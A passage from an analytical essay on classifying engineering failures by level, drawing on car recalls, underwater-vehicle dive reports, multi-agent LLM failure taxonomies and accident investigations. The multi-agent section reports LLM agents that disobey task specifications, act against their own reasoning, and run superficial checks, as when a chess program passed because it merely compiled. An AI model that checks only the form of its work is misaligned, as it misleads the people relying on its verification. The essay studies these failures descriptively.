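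Recalls are nevertheless a biased sample. A missing library that prevents a car from leaving its garage doesn't endanger anyone, so it never leads to a recall. All five recalls come from one company. The notices mostly describe the cars' behaviour, so they could leave out a lower-level cause. For example, a car might enter a closed lane because an updated list of closures arrived late, which would be a dependency fault.

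### 445 dives by an underwater vehicle

Dive reports avoid part of this bias, because crews write them whether or not anything goes wrong. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) studied reports from 445 dives by Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle used for science. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the vehicle or its operators recovered.

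| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| A departure from the plan, but the mission succeeded | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted mission | 24 | 5.4% |

Of the 192 Sentry dives with a failure event, only 24 (one in eight) ended in an aborted mission. Most surviving faults therefore did limited harm, partly because operators or the vehicle's own software dealt with them.

Thierauf and Scheutz used language models to sort each failure by its cause, the conditions in which it occurred, and its effect. The causes were hardware, software, the environment and human error, and none of them accounted for a majority of failures. They published the share of failures for each effect but not for each cause. The two language models agreed on only 68% of the classifications, so the shares for causes would have been rather uncertain even if they had been published.

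The causes also don't correspond to the six levels. A sensor that floods at depth is a broken part, not an integration fault. Two devices that interfere when they run at the same time could be a connection or dependency fault. The software examples include text that a program could not parse, and duplicate processes that kept important sensor data from the navigation system. One example of human error is close to a purpose fault, because the planners specified different data collection points from the ones the scientists wanted, so the vehicle could follow its instructions perfectly and still fail.

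The software examples count against a strong version of the first premise, because these ordinary faults got past testing and appeared at sea. But Sentry encounters no pedestrians, police officers or school buses, so higher-level faults probably have fewer chances to appear than they would in a city.

### Failures in teams of language models

Multi-agent systems, in which several language model agents divide up a task, give a very different picture. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven frameworks for building such systems. Six expert annotators read records of complete runs and built their categories from the failures they found. When annotators labelled the same records independently, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then helped apply the categories to more runs, and the latest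 version covers 1,642 runs.

The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups:

- System design accounts for about 44% of failures. The most common types are agents that repeat finished steps (16%), do not know when to stop (12%) or disobey the task's specification (12%).
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%. The largest type is an agent whose actions do not match its own reasoning (13%), and others include failing to ask for clarification (7%).
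- Verification accounts for about 24%, including checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

Most of these concern meaning or purpose. Only two types, lost conversation history and unexpected restarts of a conversation, closely resemble lower-level faults, and together they make up about 5%.

Unlike the other groups, which describe the faults themselves, the verification group describes how faults escaped detection. Cemri and colleagues found that the checking agents mostly made superficial checks. In one example, a chess program passed because its code compiled, although it did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved success by 15.6%. These results support the second premise, at least for these systems, because the existing checks covered form better than purpose. They also show that engineers can catch a larger share of higher-level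 faults.

These shares may not apply to other teams of agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their information private and work for different people or organisations. Three of the earlier study's 14 failure types (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) do not arise there because they presuppose a shared process. Together they made up about a fifth of the failures in that study. The new taxonomy also includes some types that can occur only when agents have separate owners or private information.

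Lower-level faults can also dominate. *MASLab* (2025) analyzes error logs from AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first "recruit" a set number of agents by listing them in a fixed format. With a small open model, format errors caused 22% of the incorrect outputs on one set of science questions, 53% on a broader set of exam questions, and 57% on mathematics problems. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusually poor, so it is not typical. But the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues has no category for malformed output among its 14 types, so anyone using it would have had to classify these errors as something else.

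### How a low-level fault becomes a high-level failure

Starliner behaved as though it had the wrong goal, but the cause was a wrong clock value. Classifying the failure by the capsule's behaviour would place it several levels too high. Placing a failure too low is less common, because lower-level faults tend to produce error messages that name a field, file or library.

Teams of agents have the same problem. If one agent fails to act on another's warning, it may have misjudged the warning's importance, or a fault in the messaging software may have cut the warning off. Cemri and colleagues caution that the same behaviour can have different root causes. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing such teams, also reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models judging the same failed run can disagree about why it failed.

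Even with complete records, investigators need a rule for choosing which faults to count. If they count only the last safeguard that failed, they would attribute the Tempe crash to a contextual fault, because the operator was not watching. If they count every fault whose removal would probably have prevented the death, they could reasonably include the clash between the radars and the lack of a rule for competing brake commands. If they trace each fault back to its cause, they end up at Uber's safety culture, which doesn't belong to any level. Exponent declined to assign a single root cause to the San Francisco crash because the interactions were too complex.

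### How the source influences the count

The level that seems to dominate also depends on where researchers look. Shah and colleagues' study of agentic code and Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy both cover software built around language models. Mismatched schemas and dependency drift caused half of the faults in the study, while the types closest to lower-level faults made up about 5% in the taxonomy. Shah and colleagues sampled problems that developers had repaired, while Cemri and colleagues sampled runs of software that had at least started.

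| Source | Example | What it tends to leave out | Level that seems to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired code issues | Shah and colleagues | Faults that nobody can reproduce or repair | Lower |
| Error logs | *MASLab* | The reasons for well-formed wrong answers | Syntax, in two of three tests |
| Records of runs | Cemri and colleagues | Faults that prevent a program from starting | Higher |
| Dive reports | Thierauf and Scheutz | Faults that developers repaired before the dive | None |
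| Accident reports | NTSB | Faults that did no harm | Higher |

The rows describe different stages, so they don't necessarily conflict. Issue reports come closest to showing the faults that existed during development, and accident reports to showing those that survived and did damage. Between these stages, the faults shift from mostly lower-level to mostly higher-level, as the risk argument predicts. But each row comes from a different kind of system, so the shift may reflect the systems rather than the testing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow one system from its issue tracker through its test results to its record in service and classify the faults by the same rule at every stage, which none of these studies did.
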